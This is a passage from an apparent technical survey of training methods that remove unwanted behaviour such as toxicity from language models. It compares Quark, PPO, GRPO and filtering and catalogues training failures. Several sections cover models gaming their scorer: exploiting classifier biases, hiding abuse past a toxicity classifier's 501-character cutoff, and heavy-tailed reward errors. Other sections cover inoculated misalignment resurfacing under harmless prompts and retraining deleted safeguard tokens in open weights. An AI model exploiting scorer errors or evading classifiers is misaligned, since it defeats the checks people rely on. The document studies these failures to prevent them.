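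Even the carefully trained token failed on harassment and on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's wrong answers. An instruction to be mean produced a harassment score of 50 on Qwen, compared with 25 after inoculation with an English label and 59 for the untouched base model. Most language models can already write insults on request, so they don't need a special token to be abusive.

Prompts can also elicit inoculated traits by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, inoculated against the effects of insecure code, still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. The later section on testing covers how to search for these prompts.

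The value of deletion depends on who controls the input. A company that hosts the model should do it, since it takes no effort and blocks the most obvious route to the unwanted behaviour. The company can also keep control of the label, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) recommends for hazardous knowledge. In that method, the marker token sits at the start of the model's own turn, where only the serving software can write it, and the model refuses if a user pastes the token into a message.

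Deleting the embeddings of the low-reward tokens is a weak defence if the weights are public. Each embedding is a single vector, and someone with a few hundred toxic examples could probably train a replacement. A user can also leave out the top-reward token, and the model's behaviour is then unknown because Quark's objective never trains it on prompts without a reward token. It would be safer to generate replies from the finished Quark model with the top-reward token, filter them, fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on them without any reward tokens, and release only that copy. The copy would have had no training on bad replies beyond what the base model already had.

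## How many samples and how much computation each method needs

"Sample efficiency" can refer to the number of rollouts, scorer calls or gradient steps a method needs, or to the memory it needs for extra networks. A method can need little of one and a lot of another, so the ranking of methods depends on which matters most to the person training the model.

### The four costs

Rollouts usually take the most computing time, because a model generates a reply one token at a time, whereas a gradient step processes all the tokens of a reply at once.

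Each rollout normally needs one scorer call, but the time per call varies widely. A program that counts repeated phrases takes almost no time, while people who spend 30 seconds on each reply would need 160 hours to rate 19,200 replies. A hosted classifier falls in between and may limit the rate of requests. Quark's toxicity run used 85,000 prompts and 16 sampling rounds. If every round covers every prompt, that makes 1.36 million rollouts and as many calls to Perspective API, which would take nearly 16 days at one call per second. Lu and colleagues thank the Perspective team for supporting their requests for a higher quota.

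The same run took 8,000 gradient steps on 128 replies each, or 1.02 million replies, so it trained on fewer replies than it sampled. One-round filtering instead samples once and makes several passes over the kept replies. Extra passes take less computation than new rollouts and can substitute for them until the model starts to memorise the kept replies.

Memory depends on how many networks a method needs and how many of them it trains. With the widely used Adam optimiser, a network in training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen network takes about 2. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that gives:

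| Method | Networks held | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, or GRPO without a KL term | policy | 112 GB |
| GRPO with a KL term, or Quark | policy, frozen base model | 126 GB |
| PPO with a KL penalty | policy, value network of the same size, frozen base model | 238 GB |

These figures exclude the scorer and the working memory for each batch. Training only small added weight matrices removes most of the memory requirement, because the large network stays frozen and also serves as the base model when the added matrices are switched off.

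### Quark against PPO

Lu and colleagues ran the original comparison of the two families on behaviour removal, training GPT-2 large with Quark and with KL-penalised PPO. They tested both models on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and on WritingPrompts, a set of fiction prompts that neither model had trained on. They also used both methods to shift the sentiment of generated text.

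| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average maximum toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity probability, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.520 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Perplexity, RealToxicityPrompts | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Average maximum toxicity, WritingPrompts | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.193 |
| Toxicity probability, WritingPrompts | 0.610 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Perplexity, WritingPrompts | 13.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
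| Positive continuations of negative prompts, after training towards positive text | 0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Positive continuations of positive prompts, after training towards negative text | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

Quark did better than PPO on every row, but PPO achieved most of the same improvement over GPT-2. On RealToxicityPrompts, PPO achieved 93 per cent of Quark's reduction in average maximum toxicity. The toxicity probabilities correspond to about 350 prompts out of 10,000 for Quark and 440 for PPO, a larger difference than the choice of test prompts would explain. Lu and colleagues report no error bars across seeds, so it is unknown whether a second training run would give the same order.

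The human ratings are less favourable to Quark than the paper's summary of them. On RealToxicityPrompts, raters judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12 per cent of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12 per cent, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark's text less toxic than that of every baseline. Perspective supplied both the reward and the automatic score, so readers may not notice the small difference in that score. Raters did prefer Quark to PPO on relevance to the prompt (22 to 14 per cent) and fluency (28 to 18). They also judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's on WritingPrompts (15 to 8) and closer to the target in the sentiment tests, both for positive text (16 to 6) and for negative (37 to 21).

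Lu and colleagues implemented the PPO baseline themselves and describe a grid search only for Quark's settings, so tuning PPO better might close the gap. GPT-2 is a small, old model that only continues text, so the result may not carry over to current chat models.

There is even less evidence about computation. Lu and colleagues say that Quark has fewer parameters than PPO and takes less time to train. It has fewer parameters because it drops the value network. They report about 100 GPU-hours for Quark on toxicity, spread over four GPUs, but no matching figure for PPO. Their comparison is therefore evidence about the quality of the resulting models, but doesn't show which method needed less computation.

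### GRPO against filtering at equal rollouts

Chaudhry fixed the number of rollouts in advance when comparing GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the one-round form of filtering. In each problem of the artificial task, the model had to filter or transform a range of whole numbers in several steps and give a single result, such as a count or a median. A program checked each answer exactly.

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three sets of problems, with three seeds for each set. The first set had 100 easy problems, and the second had 100 problems of mixed difficulty. The third, "curated" set contained the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved one to seven times in eight attempts, since these are the most likely to give GRPO a signal. Each run on the easy and mixed sets used 19,200 rollouts.

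| | Filtering, easy | GRPO, easy | Filtering, mixed | GRPO, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 300 new problems | 65.9% | 74.3% | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Rollouts and scorer calls per run | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Gradient steps per run | 6,920 | 300 | 1,992 | 300 |
| Tokens trained on per run | 47.2 million | 12.4 million | 15.9 million | 23.0 million |
| GPU-hours, all seeds | 21.3 | 15.5 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
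| GPU-hours including rejected settings | 51.4 | 15.5 | 29.1 | 27.1 |

GRPO led filtering by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. The two methods had equal rollouts on the first two sets, but on the curated set GRPO had 19,200 and filtering had 14,016. Chaudhry registered the curated comparison before training, but the other two were made after the test results were known.

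The method that needs fewer resources varies from row to row. On the mixed problems, the methods used the same number of rollouts, GRPO took far fewer gradient steps, and filtering processed fewer tokens and used about a quarter of the GPU time. If the eight settings that Chaudhry tried and rejected for filtering are included, filtering used slightly more computation than GRPO. On the easy problems, filtering kept more replies and trained on them for more passes, so GRPO used less on every measure except rollouts. No filtering run reached GRPO's accuracy, so filtering's savings do not make it the better choice on this task.

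The GPU-hours also need two corrections, which shift the comparison in opposite directions. Filtering's hours leave out the time to generate its replies, which Chaudhry counts in a separate 40.6-hour total that also covers several other jobs. GRPO's tuning time is zero only because Chaudhry took its settings from another group's earlier work.

Many filtering runs can share one set of replies, an advantage that is not visible in the number of rollouts per run. Chaudhry drew 38,400 replies from the base model and used them for 33 training runs with different settings, seeds and problem sets. The nine main GRPO runs had to generate 172,800 replies in total. Searching over 27 settings, as was done for filtering, would have required 518,400 with GRPO. When each scorer call is expensive, this reuse can matter more than the efficiency of a single run.

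Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtering on the curated set, using the latest model to write the replies for the second and third rounds. This resampling raised accuracy by 3.2 points compared with one round, closing about 30 per cent of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. The estimate is rough, because re-evaluating a model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points may come from GRPO learning from failures, refreshing its samples 300 times instead of three, or using a higher learning rate and more rollouts.

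### What carries over to behaviour removal

Chaudhry's study is about reasoning, where training has to make rare successes common. On the mixed set, 85 per cent of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, which the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts. GRPO raised accuracy on them from 29 to 58 per cent, while filtering left it at or below its starting level. On easy problems the base model already scored 92 per cent, and every trained model ended between 92 and 97.

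When a model misbehaves in a fifth of its replies, most prompts resemble the easy problems because acceptable replies are common. The 8-to-11-point gap is therefore a poor guide to results on ordinary toxicity prompts. It is more relevant to prompts where nearly every reply is unwanted, which leaves few acceptable replies after filtering.

The measured gains also depend on the decoding method. Chaudhry's main figures use greedy decoding, under which one round of filtering barely changed the base model's accuracy of 67.3 per cent. Under ordinary sampling, which is how people usually encounter toxic text, filtering raised accuracy from 42.5 per cent to between 51 and 54, and GRPO raised it to between 70 and 77. But a control run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3 per cent, so filtering's gain may come mostly from better formatting.

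GRPO was also tested here under conditions that are rare in behaviour removal. The checker made almost no mistakes, whereas a toxicity classifier makes errors, and 300 rounds of fresh sampling give the policy many chances to exploit them. Chaudhry set the KL coefficient to zero and did not compare how far the models drifted from the base model, so the study cannot show which method would improve more for the same drift. The lesson most likely to transfer is that training on one fixed set of replies from the base model can miss much of the possible improvement, even with many passes over the data.

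### Filtering with fresh samples

Other studies found filtering nearly as good as GRPO. In the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues described earlier, RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO, and PPO scored 52.5 per cent, about level with plain RAFT. In each iteration, both filtering and GRPO sampled four new replies to each of 1,024 prompts, drawn from about 860,000 problems.

Which method did better depended on when training stopped. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed at around iteration 100, after about 400,000 rollouts, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, meaning that the model, trained only on successes, soon wrote less varied replies and so found fewer new solutions to learn from. On this evidence, someone with a small rollout budget could reasonably prefer RAFT++.

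Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO is essentially filtered fine-tuning. With a yes-or-no reward, no KL term and probability ratios inside the clipping range, GRPO's update is a weighted sum that raises the log-probability of good replies and lowers that of bad ones. Their simplified method gives both kinds of reply a fixed weight of 0.5 and skips groups in which all replies get the same reward.

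Tests of the simplified method used five new replies per prompt at every step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 91.5 per cent with it, 92.1 with GRPO and 91.8 with PPO. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model, the scores were 83.7, 82.4 and 81.9. These results support the claim that GRPO's exact weights matter little. Calling the method supervised fine-tuning is more questionable, because ordinary supervised training never lowers the probability of a bad example. The update is closer to REINFORCE with positive and negative rewards.

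Samineni and colleagues also tested a version that trains only on good replies. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, how much training on failed replies helped varied between models.

| Study and model | When new replies arrive | Failures used | Filtering method | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, Qwen3-4B, mixed set | once | no | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Chaudhry, Qwen3-4B, curated set | three times | no | 70.1% | 77.8% |
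| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | every iteration | no | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Samineni and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | every step | no | 53.6% | 71.4% |
| Samineni and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | every step | yes | 65.9% | 71.4% |
| Samineni and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | every step | no | 56.9% | 56.0% |
| Samineni and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | every step | yes | 54.9% | 56.0% |

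Both Qwen models tested scored zero on Countdown when trained only on failures, though this method did nearly as well as the others on GSM8K. Making wrong answers less likely gives a model no information about which replies should replace them. This is less of a problem when removing a behaviour, because the base model can already produce acceptable replies.

The most plausible explanation for the disagreement between the studies is how often each one sampled new replies, which is also the explanation Chaudhry offers. The number of problems may also contribute, since a model trained for several passes on replies to 100 problems is more likely to memorise them than one trained on hundreds of thousands of problems. Training on failed replies helps in some cases but cannot be the whole explanation, because RAFT++ came close to GRPO without them. No study has varied only the sampling frequency,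 from a single draw to a new draw at every step.

Filtering also loses most of its computational advantage when it samples frequently. Samineni and colleagues say their method uses roughly as much computation and memory as GRPO. Filtering needs little computation when it samples once, and is competitive with GRPO on reasoning when it samples continually, but these studies do not show it doing both at once. For a behaviour that appears in a fifth of replies, one round is still the sensible first attempt, because a check on held-out prompts will soon show whether more are needed.

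### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose the unwanted behaviour appears once in 10,000 replies. Removing it completely requires a drift of only −ln 0.9999, or about 0.0001 nats, but finding examples of it takes most of the computation.

A run of 19,200 rollouts would contain about two unwanted replies on average, and 15 per cent of runs would contain none. With groups of eight, GRPO would get a useful signal from one group in 1,250. A replay buffer like the one He, Fried and Welleck used would need about 80,000 rollouts to collect eight such groups. Filtering would delete two replies and train the model on the rest of its own output. At the start of training with Quark, at most one reply in 2,000 in the lowest of five quantiles would be unwanted, so the lowest reward token would mostly mark harmless text.

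Scorer errors make the problem worse. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies would flag 192 of them in the same 19,200, along with the two that are really unwanted. Training against its scores would then mostly penalise harmless text. A second, more careful check of every flagged reply should come before any training, and is practical because there are fewer than 200 to read.

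Selecting prompts can produce more examples of a rare behaviour, because an average rate of one in 10,000 may come from a few prompts with a much higher rate. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 brings out the behaviour in a tenth of replies and the others never do. If all 19,200 rollouts go to those prompts, about 1,920 are unwanted, and 57 per cent of groups of eight contain both kinds of reply. RealToxicityPrompts applies the same idea by taking equal shares from each quarter of the toxicity scale.

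Finding the risky prompts also takes many samples. One reply to each of 100,000 random prompts would catch only about ten of the hundred risky ones, so complaints and logs from actual use are a better starting point if they exist. A small search can still help predict what a larger one would find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given behaviour. The highest probability observed grew predictably with the number of queries, and the paper used this to forecast behaviours at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested.

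Selecting risky prompts does not help when every prompt carries the same small risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries that yield a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. The training set also needs ordinary prompts, because a KL penalty measured only on risky prompts does not directly limit drift on other prompts.

**Seeding examples.** Another way to obtain unwanted replies is to sample from a model that produces them more readily, such as the base model instructed to misbehave. *Estimating Tail Risks* uses steering, which changes a model's internal activations to make a behaviour more likely. To correct for the steering, it weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. This technique, called importance sampling, estimated the rate of harmful replies with 5 per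 cent of the samples that plain sampling needs.

However, seeded examples may not resemble the behaviour as it naturally occurs. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared artificial examples with genuine ones from a billion stored replies. It covered 21 tasks with a small Qwen model, using behaviours with rates from about one in ten to one in 100,000. Prompting and steering took little computation, but they hardly improved beyond about 100,000 model calls, and their output remained far from the real distribution. In one task, the model occasionally swore when explaining a phrase, but steering produced near-gibberish containing a swear word. A model trained against such text could still swear in its usual way.

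Fine-tuning on genuine examples gave a closer match, but each example takes 1/p rollouts on average to find, where p is the rate of the behaviour. If the behaviour appears once in 10,000 rollouts, collecting 250 examples would take 2.5 million rollouts. Averaged over the tasks, this approach caught up with prompting only after about a million model calls. Methods that sample from the model as it trains, including the distribution matching of Khalifa and colleagues, were mostly no better, and they often failed on the rarest behaviours because they found too few examples. Xun and colleagues were training models to produce the behaviour rather than avoid it, but examples are equally scarce in both cases.

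Seeds can also be the openings of bad replies. The policy continues from the opening and gets a high reward if it recovers. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added such openings to GRPO to stop a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from following planted hints to wrong answers. The rate of this behaviour was 71.9 per cent before training, 74.8 per cent after GRPO alone, and 1.6 per cent after GRPO with stored openings. The behaviour was common in that experiment, so the result supports the technique but doesn't show that it works on rare behaviours.

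**Reusing stored data.** Every confirmed bad reply from testing, earlier runs or actual use is worth keeping, because at this rate a replacement costs 10,000 rollouts. The methods differ in how well they can use it:

- DPO can pair 500 stored bad replies with fresh acceptable ones for little more than 500 rollouts, compared with 5 million to find the bad ones again.
- Conditional training can use them directly under the label "bad".
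- Filtering has no use for a complete bad reply, but it can cut one off partway, sample continuations and keep those that recover.
- Policy-gradient methods can include them in a batch, although the ratio π/π_old assumes that the old policy wrote the reply, so a reply from another source needs a ratio based on that source.

Stored examples also change how strongly training opposes the behaviour. If every batch of 64 replies includes one stored example without a correcting weight, the behaviour appears in training about 156 times as often as the base model produces it. Stored examples are often added for this stronger effect, but the formula for the KL-penalised optimum no longer predicts the result, and the right number of examples has to be found by experiment.

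## How training goes wrong and how it shows

Reward falls in some failed fine-tuning runs, but it keeps rising when the model collapses to a few safe replies or exploits the scorer's errors. So the training log should record not just reward but also the KL divergence from the base model, the variety and length of the replies, and the share of prompts that give a training signal. Someone should also read a few dozen samples at every checkpoint.

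### Noisy advantages, with and without a value network

PPO's value network often starts with a random output layer, so its early predictions are nearly meaningless. In the running example, the expected reward is 0.8, so an accurate network would give acceptable replies an advantage of +0.2 and unwanted ones −0.8. A network that always predicts 0.5 would give them +0.5 and −0.5. Updates still point in the right direction on average, but the mean squared advantage, a rough measure of noise, rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The problem is worse if the network fails to detect where a reply turns abusive, because the penalty can then fall on harmless words that come later.

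The standard check on the value network is explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of the prediction errors divided by the variance of the rewards. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant guess and negative for predictions worse than a constant guess. If explained variance stays near zero, one can train the value network alone for a while before updating the policy, or remove the network. Removing it seems to do little harm, since GRPO did at least as well as PPO in the mathematics comparisons described earlier.

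Noise in the advantages slows training and can also make the model worse. Chaudhry ran GRPO with a coin flip in place of the reward, and accuracy fell from 67.3 to 47.7 per cent over 300 steps. This was a single run with no KL penalty, but it shows how much damage a scorer unrelated to the goal can do.

GRPO avoids the errors of a value network but has problems of its own:

- **Groups without a signal.** In Chaudhry's runs on mixed problems, the share of groups in which all eight replies earned the same reward rose from 26–29 per cent in the first 25 steps to 61–70 per cent in the last 25. When removing a behaviour, a rise like this may simply mean that the behaviour has gone.
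- **Amplified differences.** Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Eight harmless replies with scores evenly spaced from 0.94 to 0.96 get the same advantages, up to ±1.53, as eight replies spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. Leave-one-out REINFORCE avoids this, as does turning the score into a yes-or-no reward.
- **Length bias.** The original GRPO loss divides each reply's contribution by its length. An unwanted reply with an advantage of −2.65 therefore gets a push of 0.265 per token if it has 10 tokens, but only 0.0265 if it has 100. Chaudhry cites work by Liu and colleagues (2025) that found this bias makes replies longer, especially incorrect ones. Chaudhry's own runs used a corrected loss, but their replies still grew. On the test problems, the share that hit the length limit rose from 4.3 per cent for the base model to 8.7 per cent after training on the mixed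 set.

### Runaway KL and entropy collapse

If the KL keeps climbing while the reward stays flat, the model is drifting from the base model without any benefit. The cause may be a high learning rate, a low β or a faulty KL term, such as the k3 estimator placed in the reward. If removing the behaviour requires a drift of at least 0.223 nats and the logged KL is 5 nats, nearly all of the drift is unnecessary. The first response is to return to a checkpoint from before the climb and lower the learning rate, then check where the KL term enters the objective before raising β.

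The KL estimate can also turn negative, although a true KL cannot be negative. If the replies come from a distribution q instead of the policy π, the average of ln(π/π0) is KL(q‖π0) − KL(q‖π), which can be negative. An estimate that stays negative over many large batches therefore suggests that the sampler is not drawing from the policy's full distribution, perhaps because it excludes unlikely tokens.

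Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. For whole replies, it is the average of −ln π(y) over the policy's own samples. A policy that splits its probability evenly over 100 acceptable replies has an entropy of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, while one that always gives the same reply has an entropy of zero. Policy gradients tend to lower entropy because they reinforce only replies the policy has sampled, so common replies get more chances to gain probability.

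Clipping adds to this effect. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one iteration, but allows a rise from 0.8 to 0.96. The DAPO recipe sets the upper limit higher than the lower one, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further.

Collapse shows up in samples as repeated openings and near-identical replies to the same prompt. Khalifa and colleagues' two-sentence PPO model is an extreme case, even though it was trained with a KL penalty. Training without a penalty doesn't always cause collapse. Given 64 attempts per problem, Chaudhry's base model solved 98.0 per cent of 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved 95.7 to 96.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

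When the goal is to remove a behaviour, a yes-or-no reward largely stops pushing the model to narrow its output once nearly every reply passes, because most groups of replies then give no training signal. A graded classifier score keeps favouring some harmless replies over others, so using a threshold to turn it into pass or fail is a sensible first response to falling entropy.

### Mismatch between sampling and training software

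Modern systems use one program to generate replies quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their additions differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training that is meant to be on-policy therefore becomes slightly off-policy.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether these differences between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities can ruin a run on their own. It trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with vLLM, a widely used sampling program, and with a new sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly.

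| Model and method | Sampler | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, REINFORCE | vLLM | 0.574 at step 280, then down to 0.255 |
| 30 billion parameters, REINFORCE | exact match | up to 0.753 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO | vLLM, with the trainer recomputing the old probabilities | from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, and near zero after about 1,665 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO | vLLM, with its own probabilities as the old ones | down to about 0.4 |
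| 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO | exact match | steady at about 0.93 |

For the smaller model, the two programs' log-probabilities differed little on average, but the largest gaps in a batch approached 1.0, a factor of e in probability. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the estimated KL between successive policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Detecting this mismatch requires logging both programs' probabilities for the same tokens and checking the largest gaps.

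The best correction in that study weighted each token by the capped ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, and discarded whole replies with a large accumulated mismatch. Training with this correction closely tracked the exact-match run.

The cap is necessary because exact weights are unstable. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the weight as k = p + (1 − p) · e^ε, where p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the trainer's log-odds minus the sampler's. If the trainer's odds are twice the sampler's, k is 1.9 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed cap of 1.5 would reduce the first weight but not the second, although the odds differ by the same factor for both tokens. Yu and colleagues therefore use a cap that tightens as p increases. It had the best average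 over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models they tested.

Those three were mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Such models are especially vulnerable because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork.

Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself or its effect on training. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) switches from the usual BF16 number format to FP16, which rounds more finely but covers a smaller range. It multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, then divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch grows during training and controls it by repeatedly halving the learning rate.

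Training to remove toxicity from short replies is probably less likely to collapse this way. The collapses happened over hundreds of steps with replies of up to 8,192 or 20,480 tokens, whereas the usual toxicity test uses 20-token replies. Plain filtering should be at even less risk, because it uses no probability ratio and rounding differences only slightly change which replies the sampler produces.

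### Filtering: lost diversity, memorisation and easy prompts

A reply type missing from the kept set becomes less likely in the next round, so chance losses accumulate. Suppose the model reproduces its kept replies exactly and each round keeps m random acceptable replies to a prompt. Diversity, measured as the chance that two replies to that prompt are of different types, then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/m each round. After ten rounds, 35 per cent of the original diversity remains with 10 kept replies and 90 per cent with 100. With one kept reply, none remains after one round. Real models lose diversity more slowly because they also learn from other prompts, but selecting the highest-scoring replies speeds up the loss.

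Training only on successes seems to be part of the cause. Chaudhry cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcing only correct answers raised the chance of success on a single attempt but lowered it over many attempts. Penalising only wrong answers often matched GRPO. The drop over many attempts fits the rapid loss of entropy that Xiong and colleagues observed in their filtered runs. The remedies are to keep more replies per prompt, run fewer rounds and restart from the base model each round.

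Memorisation shows in the training loss. In the running example, filtering should raise the log-probability of each acceptable reply by −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats, so the loss should fall by only that much per reply. If it falls by 10 nats, the model is mostly memorising. This comparison assumes that the base model wrote the replies at temperature 1 with no cut-off. With other sampling settings, a rising loss on held-out replies that passed the filter is a sign of memorisation. Fewer passes over the data or more prompts should reduce it.

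Easy prompts can hide a failure on the difficult ones. Suppose half the prompts in a training set are harmless and get unwanted replies 1 per cent of the time, while the other half are provocative and get them 90 per cent of the time. Filtering out the unwanted replies leaves 99 replies to harmless prompts for every 10 to provocative ones. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 5 of the 100 prompts had no correct reply among 192 samples.

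The obvious remedy is capping the number of replies kept per prompt, which Chaudhry suggests but did not test. Removing the prompts that the base model always or never solved didn't help. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower, which is close to measurement error. The rate of unwanted behaviour on provocative prompts should be logged separately.

Samples become stale when the model changes but its training file does not. The loss then keeps falling while the scores of fresh replies stop improving, because the file has no examples of the model's new mistakes. In Lu and colleagues' runs, more frequent sampling lowered toxicity and made the text more varied. Perplexity fell at first and then rose, which they attribute to a trade-off with lower toxicity. It is therefore better to resample when fresh scores level off than to resample as often as possible.

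### Labels that stop working

A model trained with reward tokens can ignore them, because they barely help it predict the text. A 20-token reply with a perplexity of 11 has a total loss of 20 · ln 11, or 48 nats. If a fifth of the replies are labelled "bad", conditioning on the label can lower that loss by at most 0.50 nats, and if only 1 per cent are bad, by at most 0.056 nats. In a short run, the model may learn almost nothing from so weak a signal.

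One can test for this by sampling replies to the same prompts under the best and worst labels and comparing their scores. The labels worked in Lu and colleagues' runs, where each better quantile label gave less toxic replies throughout training. Drawing equally from each label, as Quark does, strengthens the signal from rare bad replies. Longer training, or a plain-language label whose meaning the model has already learned, may also help.

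Quantile labels have the opposite problem late in training, when they still influence the model's output but no longer track the unwanted behaviour. Once nearly every new reply is clean, four of Quark's five labels cover only harmless text, sorted by small differences in classifier score. This shows in the scores at the boundaries between quantiles. If they are 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, further training mostly teaches the model which harmless wording the classifier scores higher. It is then time to stop training or switch to a fixed threshold.

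### Exploiting the scorer

Every method can exploit errors in the scorer, and a toxicity classifier that wrongly flags certain topics or dialects makes this easy. Suppose 20 per cent of the base model's replies are insults, with a reward of 0.1. Another 8 per cent are harmless replies that mention a minority group or use a minority dialect, and the classifier gives them only 0.6. The remaining 72 per cent are other harmless replies, with a reward of 0.95. The formulas from earlier sections give the following targets.

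| Training target | Insults | Harmless replies with the wrongly penalised topic or dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 8% |
| Filter with threshold 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| Filter with threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| KL-penalised reward, β = 0.5 | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| KL-penalised reward, β = 0.1 | 0.006% | 0.3% |
| Best of 4 | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| Quark's top fifth at the first sort, β = 0.05 | 0.95% | 0.4% |

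Only the lower threshold removes the insults and keeps the harmless replies. The other methods that nearly eliminate insults also nearly eliminate the topic or dialect, yet the average classifier score improves. Removing the harmless 8 per cent along with the insults raises reverse KL only slightly, from 0.223 to 0.329 nats.

The scores in this example are invented, but real classifiers make these errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe early tests by Jigsaw in which Perspective API scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It disproportionately flags African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Similar classifiers have also labelled replies arguing against hate speech as hateful. A model trained on such a score could learn not to object to a racist prompt.

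Detoxification has had this side effect in practice. Xu and colleagues' detoxified model became worse at predicting text, especially text about minority groups. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models inherit Perspective's biases.

A model can also earn reward by producing toxic text that the classifier misses. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 but gave the same insult in English 0.97. It also systematically missed implicit hate speech and scored only the first 501 characters of a text. That limit doesn't affect 20-token replies, but in a long answer a model could put all its abuse after the cutoff.

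Counting mentions of identity groups and markers of dialect before and after training can reveal avoidance, provided the prompts are ones where they would naturally appear. Reading the rejected replies is more direct, because the harmless ones show what the model is learning to avoid. A second scorer helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. A lower threshold or a set of hand-checked harmless replies may correct the problem. If neither does, the scorer needs replacing.

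Perspective is no longer a practical choice for new projects. The service will close at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February and offers no help with migration. Some replacements share its faults. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and that its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models for screening text, let the user define the unwanted behaviour in a prompt. This is more flexible, but the definition then needs testing and version control.

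### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from scorer errors by keeping the policy near the base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no gain in true quality.

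A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that scorer errors give a reward above t with probability 1/t³ under the base model, so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion replies. A policy that gives such replies 1 per cent of the time raises average reward by at least 10, with a KL of 0.15 nats. It can get the same gain with less KL by using rarer, larger errors less often. Rewards above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and giving them once in 100,000 replies also adds at least 10, with a KL of only 0.0003 nats.

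With a light tail, the probability might instead be e⁻ᵗ. The same two strategies would then each require about 10 nats, so exploiting rarer errors would not reduce the KL divergence needed. By contrast, heavy-tailed rewards make Z, the normalising sum in the formula for π*, infinite for every β, so no penalty gives the objective a finite optimum.

Filtering can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under slightly stronger conditions, raising the threshold on a reward with heavy-tailed errors eventually selects replies whose quality is no better than average. Nearly all of these replies pass because of an extreme error in their reward. Kwa and colleagues also think a controller that targets a fixed KL would probably fail to protect quality.

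The result is about what can happen, and has important limits:

- A bounded reward rules it out, so it cannot happen with a classifier score between 0 and 1. Converting that score to log-odds would remove the bound.
- The low-KL policies exist, but training might not find them.
- The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. In a search for high-scoring token sequences, using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have added only about 0.026 to the reward for a KL of 13.35 nats.

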